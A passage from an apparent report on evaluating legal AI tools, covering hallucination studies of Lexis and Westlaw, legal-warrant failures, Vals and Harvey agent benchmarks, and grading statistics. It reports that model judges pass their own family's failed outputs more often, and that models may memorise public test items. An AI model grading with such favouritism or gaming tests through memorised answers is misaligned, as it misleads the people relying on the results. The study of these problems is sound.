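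All these intervals assume that the test cases are independent. Suppose the 300 questions came from 100 client files, three from each. Questions from one file share a lease, a landlord and a set of facts, so if the assistant misreads the lease, it may get all three wrong. Miller allows for this by adding a term to the standard error (SE), which measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to the next:

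SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, s̄ is the average, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same file. Several failures in the same file make the sum larger. If the 12 failures came from 12 different files, the interval would stay almost the same. If they came from four files, three in each, the 300 questions would carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 1.6% to 9.8%.

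The effect can be large. Miller found that this correction tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage, though it added only a tenth on another. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tested models in strategic games with repeated trials, found that allowing for related trials made its intervals a median of 4.1 times wider. Liang and colleagues kept related questions together when they divided their data, but their Wilson intervals treat the 300 test questions as independent and so may be too narrow. The housing practice can avoid most of the problem by taking one question from each file. With few files, even the corrected formula is unreliable, as Bowyer and colleagues showed in simulations.

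The practice can use the same cases to compare two products. Suppose the first assistant fails 12 of the 300 questions and a rival fails 20, including eight that both fail. Only the questions that one product passes and the other fails help show which is better. The rival alone fails 12 of these, and the first assistant alone fails four. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8% of the time, so the result is only moderate evidence that the first assistant is better.

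### Difficulties special to legal work

Lawyers may disagree about the correct answer. Two appeal courts may have read the same statute differently, or a tenants' lawyer may want to hear about a defence that a neutral expert would call weak. For such questions, the reference answer can require the assistant to explain the disagreement, so that presenting one side as settled law counts as an error. If the graders still can't agree on six answers, the practice can report both possible totals, 12 failures (4%) and 18 failures (6%). Williams suggests that groups of specialists could maintain their own reference answers, but leaves open who would settle conflicts between them.

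Real client files are awkward to use in tests because they are confidential. Sending a client's question to a vendor for a test needs the same care as sending it in live work, and removing personal details can alter the legal problem. For example, deleting the dates from an eviction notice makes it impossible to work out the deadline. Moving every date by the same number of weeks preserves the deadline and the days of the week, but it might move the events past a change in the law. Synthetic cases avoid these problems, but several Stanford teams found that their invented users were too generic to stand in for real ones.

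Reference answers also go out of date. If the state changes its notice period, an assistant that gives the new one will be marked wrong until the reference answer is updated. Each reference answer should have a date and a list of the authorities it relies on, so that the practice can find the answers it needs to rewrite. These records will also help when the practice retests the assistant after launch.

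Finally, a model may answer test questions correctly because it memorised the answers during training. Public benchmarks carry this risk, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce it. NIST has begun testing models on data their developers haven't seen, but the programme starts with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). A practice's own files are safer, but if a dispute ended in a published decision, the assistant may find that decision in its database and copy the outcome. The practice should leave out such cases or hide the decision from the search.

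### What Williams asks of an evaluation system

Williams studied New York's court rules, policies, bar reports and hearing testimony to work out what lawyers would need from an evaluation system in order to meet their duties. He arrived at fifteen requirements, which the housing example can illustrate:

| Requirement | What it means for the housing practice |
|---|---|
| Failure rates by task | Four failures in 24 questions on subsidised tenancies |
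| Operational measures | Time saved, rework, and the share of answers lawyers accept unchanged |
| Comparison with current practice | How often paralegals get the same questions wrong without the assistant |
| Defined types of error | For example, accepting a false premise in the question |
| Thresholds by task | A stricter limit for deadlines than for background research |
| Shared benchmarks | Public questions and answers for comparing products |
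| A portable test harness | Software the practice can run on its own files |
| A method for establishing correct answers | An agreed way to write reference answers and settle disputes |
| Conditions attached to results | Task, type and length of documents, jurisdiction and version |
| Reporting by task | No single score for the whole product |
| Currency | New tests when the tool, the law or the test data change |
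| Provenance | A history of the tool and the test data |
| Confidentiality | No exposure of client material during testing |
| Robustness to real inputs | Photographed notices and long scanned files |
| Languages and jurisdictions | Separate results for Spanish and for other states' law |

The portable harness matters most to the housing practice, because no public benchmark is likely to match its clients, documents and local law. Williams infers the need for a harness from a legal aid playbook, as New York's documents contain no explicit request for one. Under the playbook, organisations should plan pilots with a defined use, a reviewer and measures of success, and track their error rates. The inference seems fair, because an organisation can't track an error rate without some way to run and grade cases. Free evaluation software exists, but it requires technical skills that most small practices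 don't have.

### Who can afford it

Preparing and grading 300 cases takes 200 hours if each reference answer takes half an hour to write and each output takes ten minutes to grade. A large firm can pay for that, but a legal aid office with a queue of tenants facing eviction probably can't. Williams raises this objection himself and argues that courts and bar associations have left the testing to the people least able to do it.

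Five practices in the same state could share the work, each spending 40 hours to contribute 60 cases. They could also pool their results, since a result such as "four failures in 24 questions on subsidised tenancies" reveals nothing confidential about their clients. To combine the counts, the practices would need to test the same configuration and grade severity in the same way.

Some shared test sets exist. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) includes Housing Statute QA, with questions such as whether a landlord can evict a tenant for failing to dispose of waste. These questions could be a first check, but they are much simpler than a client's file, and models may have trained on them. LegalBench, whose original contributors included legal aid organisations, is collecting tasks for a second version, which is meant to test automated graders rather than research assistants.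 Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* describes work on labelled datasets and benchmarks for legal help, including housing. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Legal Help Commons* lists a collection from the same lab with a common list of tasks, datasets and evaluation rubrics.

Work on pooling results is much less advanced. Williams found that organisations test tools separately, on small samples and with different methods, so nobody can combine the figures. Law firms keep results private for commercial advantage, which matters less to legal aid bodies because they don't compete for clients.

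A practice that has nobody to share with can still test its most dangerous task. For eviction deadlines, 73 cases would take about 49 hours the first time and about 12 hours for each later version, as long as the law stays the same.

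## Tests of legal research answers

The housing practice could also start from other people's published tests, many of which put legal research questions to a system and check its answers and citations. The early work looked at general chatbots. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues found that general-purpose language models hallucinated on between 58% and 82% of legal queries on average.

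By early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which dominate legal research in the United States, were selling tools that used retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions from their own databases. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said the technique cut hallucinations in a Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

### The Stanford study of commercial tools

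Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, the first systematic study of commercial legal research tools. They publicly registered their 202 queries on 22 March 2024, before running any of them, so they couldn't later select the ones that made the tools look bad. Forty came word for word from LegalBench and a bar exam course, and the researchers wrote or adapted the rest.

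| Type of query | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | Bar exam questions, or what a court held in a case |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight by casting a shadow on solar panels |
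| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named 1994 case |

The researchers ran the queries on Lexis+ AI and on two Thomson Reuters products. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice guides written by the company's editors. For comparison, they also tested GPT-4 without search.

Graders first decided whether each answer was correct. One false statement made an answer incorrect, but a partial answer counted as correct if everything in it was true. The graders then checked the citations in correct answers. Suppose the question is whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. The correct answer is "yes". That answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that recognised the right, and ungrounded if it cites nothing. It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v.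 Arizona*, a case about police questioning, because the source is real but doesn't support the statement.

The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as accurate if it was correct and grounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete.

One of three graders scored each answer. A fourth grader, who had seen only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and gave 41 of them the same final label, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. That is good agreement for legal work, although the labels differed for about one answer in seven.

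| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 words |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 words |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over one in six | 175 words |

The article also gives Westlaw's accuracy as 41%. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but the vendors' claims were wrong under this definition. The rates also make tools that often fail to answer look more reliable than they are. If we leave out incomplete answers, the hallucination rate rises to about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and nearly half for Practical Law's.

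Westlaw's tool wrote longer answers, which gave it more chances to make a mistake. If Lexis+ AI had written answers of the same length and made errors at its usual rate per word, the share of its answers with errors would have risen from 21% to about 31%. So length might explain a little under half of the gap between the two tools.

The tools showed which documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could often see what had gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the retrieved documents seemed relevant. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw's tool. Westlaw's tool also sometimes repeated a statement from an overruled case without citing the case, which makes the error harder to find. The researchers suspected that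 the software was suppressing citations to bad law but leaving the bad law in the answer.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) misreports the headline figures as the share of answers with fabricated citations. Most of the examples that Magesh and colleagues print involve real cases. In one, a user asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, and the tool offered a real case by a different judge. LexisNexis could say that the citation was "hallucination-free" because the link led to a real document.

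### The dispute over the product, and what the rates mean now

The first public version of the study, in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product for general legal research. The researchers replied that they had asked for access to AI-Assisted Research and that the company had refused. The company then gave them access, and they ran the same queries on that tool between 23 and 27 May.

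The objection was fair about the incomplete answers, because Practical Law's guides don't contain all the cases and statutes needed to answer the queries. But the product that Thomson Reuters considered the right one to test hallucinated nearly twice as often.

These products date from 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study predates the release of Lexis's Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel in August 2025. The newer tools still make mistakes. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific (2026), though one case can't show how often such errors occur.

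Magesh and colleagues say they deliberately chose challenging queries, partly to test the marketing, so even in 2024 the 17% and 33% were not estimates of how often lawyers would meet a hallucination in ordinary work. The real rates may not have been lower, because the tools did best on the false-premise questions, which look like traps, and worse on the kinds of question that lawyers normally ask. Reweighting the results, as the housing practice did with its own, would require knowing how often lawyers ask each kind of question, and only the vendors have that information.

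### Why a real citation is not enough

The easiest check on a citation is whether the case exists. Liu and colleagues had eight versions of ChatGPT draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then looked up the more than 8,000 citations in the drafts. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases. The rate fell from around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates are lower bounds on citation errors, because a real case cited for a point it doesn't support would pass.

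A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same kind of error in commercial tools, saying that the Westlaw and Lexis products often cite cases that "do not stand for the principles" in the answer. In the defender's example, a question about temporary insanity in Missouri produced an answer that sounded reasonable, but the cited case did not support it.

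Software can help check whether an opinion supports a claim, provided it has the right opinion to read. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models the full text of New York Court of Appeals decisions and 3,396 short claims about them. The models had to classify each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the decision. The best model reached 97% accuracy. Missing support was harder to detect than contradiction, and performance dropped most on claims that added a plausible but fabricated citation. A language model wrote the claims, so errors in real briefs may be harder to catch. Even when a decision fully supports a claim, it may not govern the client's problem.

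Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) build a framework around this last difficulty in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*. They ask whether the cited authority entitles the system to make its claim, which depends on the claim, the authority and the context, including the court, the date and the stage of the case. A claim has legal warrant if the authority exists, supports the claim, applies in that context, is still current and has the legal force that the answer gives it. They distinguish eight kinds of failure:

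| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Existence | In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed cases that ChatGPT had invented |
| Attribution | Westlaw's 2024 tool cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held |
| Authority status | An answer presents a dissenting judge's view as binding law |
| Jurisdiction | An answer about housing in British Columbia relies on a California trial court's order |
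| Temporality | An answer applies the abortion test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022 |
| Procedural posture | Lexis+ AI turned a rule for trial courts awarding lawyers' fees into a rule for appeal courts reviewing them |
| False-premise compliance | A user asks why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the same-sex marriage case, and the system supplies reasons, although she joined the majority |
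| Epistemic overreach | A tenant without heating asks how long they have to file a claim, and the system says 30 days without knowing where they live |

One answer can fail in several of these ways. Only the first is about whether the source exists.

### A wrong deadline from a real rule

In Taranukhin and Shwartz's main example, a person has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs. The court entered judgment on 1 May 2026, and the person asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. The system's answer is yes, with a citation to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A).

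The answer is wrong because the cited rule doesn't apply to this person's case. Rule 4(a)(1)(B) extends the deadline to 60 days if either side is the federal government or one of its agencies, as the Department is. A citation checker still passes the answer because the cited rule exists, and a test of relevance passes it because the rule deals with deadlines for civil appeals. A checker that compares the sentence with its source may also find nothing wrong, since the rule does set a 30-day deadline.

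Thirty days from 1 May is Sunday 31 May, so the deadline would move to Monday 1 June. The real deadline is 30 June. Someone who gets this answer on 10 June will think they have lost their right to appeal, when they still have 20 days. The reverse mistake would be more dangerous, because someone who had lost to a private company and thought they had 60 days could file too late.

The 30-day answer, with the same wording and citation, would have been right if the opponent had been a private company. A grader therefore can't tell whether it is right without the facts of the case.

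Declining to answer is not a good solution either. A response that only recommends seeing a lawyer contains nothing false, but it omits the 60-day rule that the person needed. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore grade the type of response separately, giving credit for answering, narrowing the answer, asking for a missing fact, warning, declining or correcting the user, whichever the situation calls for. Their model answer gives both deadlines, explains why the longer one applies and tells the person to check who the parties are.

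The framework also has a way to count serious errors more heavily:

weighted error = (total weight of the unsupported claims) / (total weight of all claims that matter)

Suppose an answer makes four minor claims with a weight of 1 each and states a deadline with a weight of 6. If only the deadline is wrong, the error rate is 20% unweighted and 60% weighted. Because the result depends on the weights, Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluators to set them before the test and report how much other weights would change the result.

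The framework has so far been tried only in a small pilot. The pilot used six questions, each with three answers written by hand: one that confidently applies the default rule, one that refuses, and one that limits itself to what the law supports. Because none of the 18 answers came from a deployed system, they can't show how often real products fail in these ways. All the sources in the answers were real and relevant by design, so some answers were certain to pass a citation check and still fail on warrant.

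Magesh and colleagues would already count the 30-day answer as a hallucination, because it is false. The framework adds the reason for the error, which a developer must know to fix it. Taranukhin and Shwartz admit that their proposal would be less urgent if the extra detail rarely changed which system scored best or what evaluators thought was wrong with each system. They estimate that testing this on real products would take 125 to 250 expert hours for a first set of 250 questions.

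### Vals's comparison with lawyers

Vals AI published two studies in 2025 that compared AI tools with lawyers. In the February report, from which LexisNexis withdrew, AI did better than the lawyers on four of the seven tasks, according to Intellek's *Legal AI in 2025* (2025). Vals left research on statutes and case law for a second report.

That report, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, came out in October and compared three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers from a US firm. Law firms contributed 200 questions and reference answers. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and form for 10%.

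The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal products, at 80%, but its sources scored six points lower than theirs on average.

Graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, with two for an answer that reached the right conclusion but had minor errors or omissions. An accuracy score of 80% could therefore mean that a fifth of a product's answers were completely wrong and the rest were perfect, or, as a lawyer would much prefer, that 60% had minor errors and none had serious ones.

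Vals also reports that AI beat the lawyers on 150 questions by an average of 31 percentage points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. These margins imply an average lead for AI of at least 21 points, but its lead in the published overall scores is between 5 and 9. Vals may have calculated the margins on a different basis, so the overall scores are safer to use.

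Part of the lead comes from how lawyers write. On a question about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, the AI products scored 80% to 100% because they explained the exceptions in detail. The lawyers' short answer left most of them out and scored 18%. But on a California question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker", the lawyers scored 100% because they recognised the vocabulary of securities sales. Some of the AI products misread it as a question about real estate.

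Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, and only ChatGPT did as well on these as on the rest. One question required a survey of all fifty states. Counsel Stack timed out on it, and Alexi gave an incomplete summary from a secondary source. Even the lawyers scored only 55%. Vals didn't use any special workflows the products had for such surveys, so the products might do better in practice. One question is also not much of a test of LexisNexis's advertised claim, noted in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), that its fifty-state surveys take minutes where research once took weeks.

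The products that most US lawyers use are missing from the results. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and vLex, another large research company, withdrew. Vals lets any vendor withdraw before publication, and it has a customer relationship with at least one of the participants. Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published* (2025) mentions that some vendors complain that results are out of date by the time they appear, three months after the test. The complaint is reasonable, but it applies equally to the vendors who stayed. A vendor is more likely to withdraw after a bad result than a good one, so the published scores are probably better than those of the whole market.

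### Legal Research Bench

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Vals's next test, which is much stricter. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 research questions, spending about four hours on each. Each question has a rubric with an average of nine criteria. To pass, an answer must meet every criterion, and its links must lead to the authorities it names. A system's all-pass rate is the share of questions it passes.

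In one question, a Virginia company leases two refrigerated trailers whose compressors fail after four months. The manufacturer goes bankrupt and won't honour the warranty, and the company wants to know whether it can stop paying the leasing firm. It can't, because under Virginia law the payments in this type of lease don't depend on whether the goods work. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but failed because it missed one of the twelve criteria. Kimi K2.6 also failed, because it cited nothing, although it met all twelve criteria.

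The researchers gave thirteen models the same tools, including web search and a free database of court opinions, and up to three hours per question. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the available rubric points, but its all-pass rate was only 42.9%, the highest of any model. Without the tools, that rate fell to 8.7%, so most of its success came from finding and reading the law. Searching more didn't necessarily help. Kimi K2.6 made 112 tool calls per question, about four times as many as Claude Opus 4.8, but passed only 15.5%.

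Scores have risen since then. The leaderboard in Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) covered 91 models on 5 November 2026, using only the 208 questions that Vals keeps private:

| Model | All-pass rate | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.77% | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 55.29% | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.29% | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
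| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.29% | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.75% | $2.82 | 12 minutes |

Gemini 4 Carbon passed 116 of the 208 questions, one more than each of the three models below it. The 95% interval for its all-pass rate runs from about 49% to 62%, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from the order of the top four. Cost might matter more, since Muse Spark 1.3 Max did practically as well for a fifteenth of the price. Newer versions don't always do better either. GPT-6 Astra passed 39.42% of the questions, compared with 48.08% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

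The 55.77% and Lexis+ AI's 65% in 2024 don't show that AI has become worse at legal research, because the two tests grade answers differently. The Stanford graders accepted partial answers as long as they contained nothing false. On Legal Research Bench, an answer fails if one required element is missing. The newer test can also be more lenient, because its rubrics list what an answer must contain. An answer could pass despite a false statement that doesn't affect any criterion, while the Stanford graders would have called it a hallucination. Long answers leave more room for such statements, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 words per answer, more than four times the attorneys' average.

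Results also vary by area of law. Across all 91 models, the average all-pass rate was 48.8% on health law but 15.9% on family law. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on family law, passing 10 of 22 questions, with an interval of about 27% to 65%. Questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions, were harder for every model.

GPT-5.4, a language model, grades all the answers. Drozdov and colleagues compared it with three attorneys on 45 answers, and its pass or fail grade matched the majority's on 39. Individual attorneys agreed with each other about as often, so GPT-5.4 seems good enough as a grader for comparing models. Each model answered each question only once, so the results don't show whether it would give the same answer again.

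Legal Research Bench provides more information about severity than the earlier tests do, because its rubrics give the most weight to the central legal conclusion. In the original thirteen-model test, about 41% of failures involved missing at least one top-weighted criterion. Many of the other failures were also substantive, such as leaving out a required statute. The rubric weights show how important a point is to the answer, but not what would happen to the client if it were missing. For example, a wrong appeal deadline and a wrong account of a tax penalty could both be central errors, but only the wrong deadline would end the case.

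The leaderboard ranks models that use Vals's own tools, so it doesn't measure how well the current Westlaw or Lexis products work. Those products have larger databases and software that flags overruled cases. A firm choosing between two such products would still have to run its own test.

None of these studies had lawyers check the AI's answers before grading, so they don't measure how often lawyers would catch its errors. The lawyers in the Vals report worked without AI, and the models on Legal Research Bench submitted their answers without review. A family lawyer might notice at once that a family law answer leaves out the leading case, but a lawyer new to the field might miss the omission and send the answer to the client.

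## Tests of complete pieces of legal work

Lawyers usually research a question so that they can write something, such as a memo, a contract or a court filing. In May 2026 Harvey, the company that sells the legal assistant of the same name, released a benchmark for this longer work. *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes more than 1,200 tasks in 24 practice areas. In each, an AI agent gets a short instruction, like a partner's request to an associate, and a folder of documents about one client matter. The agent has to work out which documents are relevant and produce a document that a lawyer could review.

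Experts wrote more than 75,000 pass-or-fail criteria for the Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), or about 60 per task. As on Legal Research Bench, an agent completes a task only if its work meets every criterion, so the main result is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks completed. Published results also give the criterion pass rate, the share of all criteria met.

### The change-of-control task

In one task, a buyer is about to pay $458 million for a fictional company, Crestview Software Solutions. Some of Crestview's contracts contain change-of-control provisions, which give the other party rights if the company gets a new owner, so a customer might be able to cancel. The buyer's lawyers need to find these provisions before the deal closes.

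The published version, *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts*, lists 19 documents, including two credit agreements, a lease and an employment agreement. Eight are material contracts, and the others may or may not matter. The agent gets a file name and a one-sentence instruction to review the documents for change-of-control and assignment provisions and write a comprehensive report, but isn't told how many problems there are.

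The documents contain nine planted legal issues. The rubric has 57 criteria, between four and nine for each issue, covering the facts, the severity, the money at risk and the recommended action. An easy criterion is whether the report notices that the Pinnacle licence stops being exclusive after a change of control. Harder criteria require the agent to add up the financial exposure across contracts, build a timeline of the consents and waivers the buyer needs, and reconcile contracts that define "change of control" differently.

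Suppose a report finds all nine issues but leaves one contract out of the total exposure. It meets 56 of the 57 criteria, or 98%, and gets no credit.

Planting known problems in the test makes it possible to catch omissions, but the results show less about how an agent would handle a problem that nobody planned. Practising lawyers started from real client matters, but Harvey also used software to generate scenarios and documents, which may be tidier than a real company's files.

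Harvey added 500 contracting tasks to its Legal Agent Bench in June. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) gives the example of a half-finished negotiation over a services agreement, in which the other side has sent back another round of edits. The agent has to accept the points the parties now agree on, keep negotiating where it has authority, reject unacceptable terms and refer the rest to a human. This tests whether the agent recognises the limits of its authority, which a research question can't do.

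### What 96% of the criteria is worth

Vals AI runs LAB on 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first on its leaderboard of 19 November 2026, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). It met 96.3% of the criteria and completed 27.1% of the tasks.

If each task has 60 criteria, and the agent fails each one independently 3.7% of the time, its chance of completing a task is:

0.963^60 ≈ 10%

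The observed rate is more than twice as high. Tasks differ in length, and short ones are easier to complete, which explains some of the gap. In the public tasks Anthropic used to test its own model, the number of criteria ranged from 23 to 194, with a median of 56. If the private tasks span a similar range, about half would have to be as short as the shortest for length to explain the whole gap. So the errors probably cluster in certain tasks. An agent that misreads a contract may get the facts, severity and recommendation wrong in one task, but make no errors in another.

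The agent missed an average of about 2.2 criteria per task, or about three per failed task. A lawyer who receives one of these failed reports has a document that meets about 95% of the criteria, with nothing to show where the gaps are. If errors were independent, an agent would need to meet 98.9% of the criteria to complete half its tasks, and 99.8% to complete nine in ten.

With only 120 tasks, the all-pass rate is also imprecise:

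SE = √(0.271 × 0.729 / 120) ≈ 4.1 percentage points

The 95% interval runs from about 20% to 36%. Muse Ember and Muse Spark Open tied for second place at 25.0%, two and a half tasks fewer than the leader. (A task counts as half when the two graders disagree.) Even a more precise task-by-task comparison wouldn't show that the leader is better than Muse Ember. If the leader had completed three tasks that Muse Ember failed, and Muse Ember none that the leader failed, two equally good systems would still produce a split that one-sided a quarter of the time. The difference in price is much clearer. Gemini 4 Argon costs $10.55 per task and Muse Ember costs $0.12.

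Results for single practice areas are even weaker evidence, because the private set has only five tasks in each area. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, May 2026) reported that the best model overall, Claude Opus 4.7, completed 7.1% of tasks, and that a different model led in each of three groups of practice areas. It concluded that firms should match the model to the work. That may be good advice, but 7.1% of 120 tasks is only eight or nine, and one or two tasks could decide which model leads in a group of 40.

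### One benchmark, several versions

The research company Artificial Analysis runs its own version on Harvey's private tasks. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes this version as it launched in July, with a simple tool for running code in place of Harvey's tools and new instructions for the agent. It also failed any document with the wrong file name, whereas Harvey's software accepts a near match. The best model completed 14.2% of tasks.

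The current version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, adds a check for hallucinations. Graders compare the finished document with the source files, and a task scores zero if the document contains a false statement that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Harvey's studies had found that hallucinations strongly affected which documents lawyers preferred.

This check catches false statements that grading with a rubric can miss. Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, the highest share among the top 15 systems, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and completed only 8.9% of tasks under the new rule.

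The next table compares Vals's results, which depend on the rubric alone, with those of Artificial Analysis:

| Model | Completed, rubric only | Completed, with hallucination check | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
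| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.1% | 11.1% | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

The two OpenAI models hallucinate very little and score almost the same on both boards, while the scores of the four models above them drop by about half from one board to the other. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks twelfth on Vals's board and second on the other. The hallucination check probably explains much of the difference between the boards, but they also use different tools and graders, and Vals warns that the two sets of scores are not comparable.

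The same model can complete very different shares of tasks in different evaluations. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on 1,235 of the public tasks with its own software, and the model met 93.7% of the criteria and completed 23.6% of the tasks. When Harvey tested the same model on its private tasks, it met 94.1% of the criteria but completed only 11.7% of the tasks. The private tasks may be harder, or differences in tools and grading may account for the gap. Developers can also train on the public tasks and their rubrics, which Harvey has published. These figures don't show how much each factor contributed.

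The scaffold around a model can matter more than the choice of model. In a student project at Stanford, a small open model met 40% of the criteria with Harvey's standard scaffold and 69% with one designed for legal work, with no change to the model itself. The legal scaffold made the model plan, tie each point to a source and repair its draft. But the same scaffold lowered the score of the much stronger GPT-5.5 from 85% of criteria to 76%. Even with the legal scaffold, the small model didn't complete any of the 188 test tasks.

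Harvey saw similarly mixed effects on APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor that covers the work of corporate lawyers, investment banking analysts and consultants. When Harvey ran the corporate law tasks in its own scaffold, Claude Fable 5 scored 7.7 points above its published result and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 4.2 points below its own.

Sometimes the system under test includes a second model. Claude Fable 5.1 refuses some requests and passes them to an older Claude model. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the system completed 6.67% of LAB tasks, or 5.83% when Vals counted tasks that used the older model as failures.

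A LAB score therefore applies to a model in one set-up. A law firm that buys a product built on Gemini 4 Argon will get a different scaffold, other document tools and perhaps a legal database, so the product could score above or below 27.1%. LawSites suggests that firms could ask vendors to report their products' results on specific LAB practice areas. Those results would better reflect the system a firm actually uses, provided that an outsider runs the products on private tasks.

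### Who grades the work

Having lawyers grade LAB would be very expensive. If 120 tasks have 60 criteria each, grading one system takes 7,200 decisions. At a minute per decision, grading all 44 systems on Vals's leaderboard would take more than 5,000 hours.

Lawyers also disagree with each other, as Thomson Reuters found with its own attorneys. Dividing the work into narrow criteria reduces this disagreement. Two lawyers will probably agree on whether a report mentions the Pinnacle licence, but they might still disagree on whether the risk is "high" or "medium".

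All the LAB results above come from model judges, which are language models that grade another system's output. Vals uses two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each grades every criterion, and Vals averages their all-pass rates. If one judge passes everything in a task and the other fails a single criterion, the task counts as half complete. The leader's 27.08% equals 32.5 tasks out of 120, so the judges must have disagreed about at least one task.

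Small grading errors have a large effect on the all-pass rate. If a judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that a report satisfies, the criterion pass rate barely changes, but a report that satisfies all 60 of its criteria has only a 55% chance of passing (0.99^60). Wrongly passing unmet criteria inflates the all-pass rate. If a judge does this for one in five unmet criteria, a fifth of the reports that miss exactly one criterion will pass.

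AI judges may also favour their own outputs and those of models in the same family. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with criteria that a program could check, so there was no doubt about the right grade. When an output failed a criterion, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if the output came from the judge itself or a model in its family. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of other models' failures might wrongly pass more than 15% of its own family's. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The results were similar on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against rubrics written by physicians.

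Artificial Analysis uses three AI models as judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business. It found minimal self-preference among them and averages their grades as a precaution. OpenAI systems hold five of the top six places on its leaderboard. Their low hallucination counts are a good explanation, but because one judge is an OpenAI model, it would be worth having lawyers regrade a sample.

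### Checking a judge against experts

Experts audit a model judge by regrading a sample of the documents it graded, without seeing its grades or knowing which system wrote each document. The research institute RAND warns that model judges can differ from expert judgement, particularly in specialised fields.

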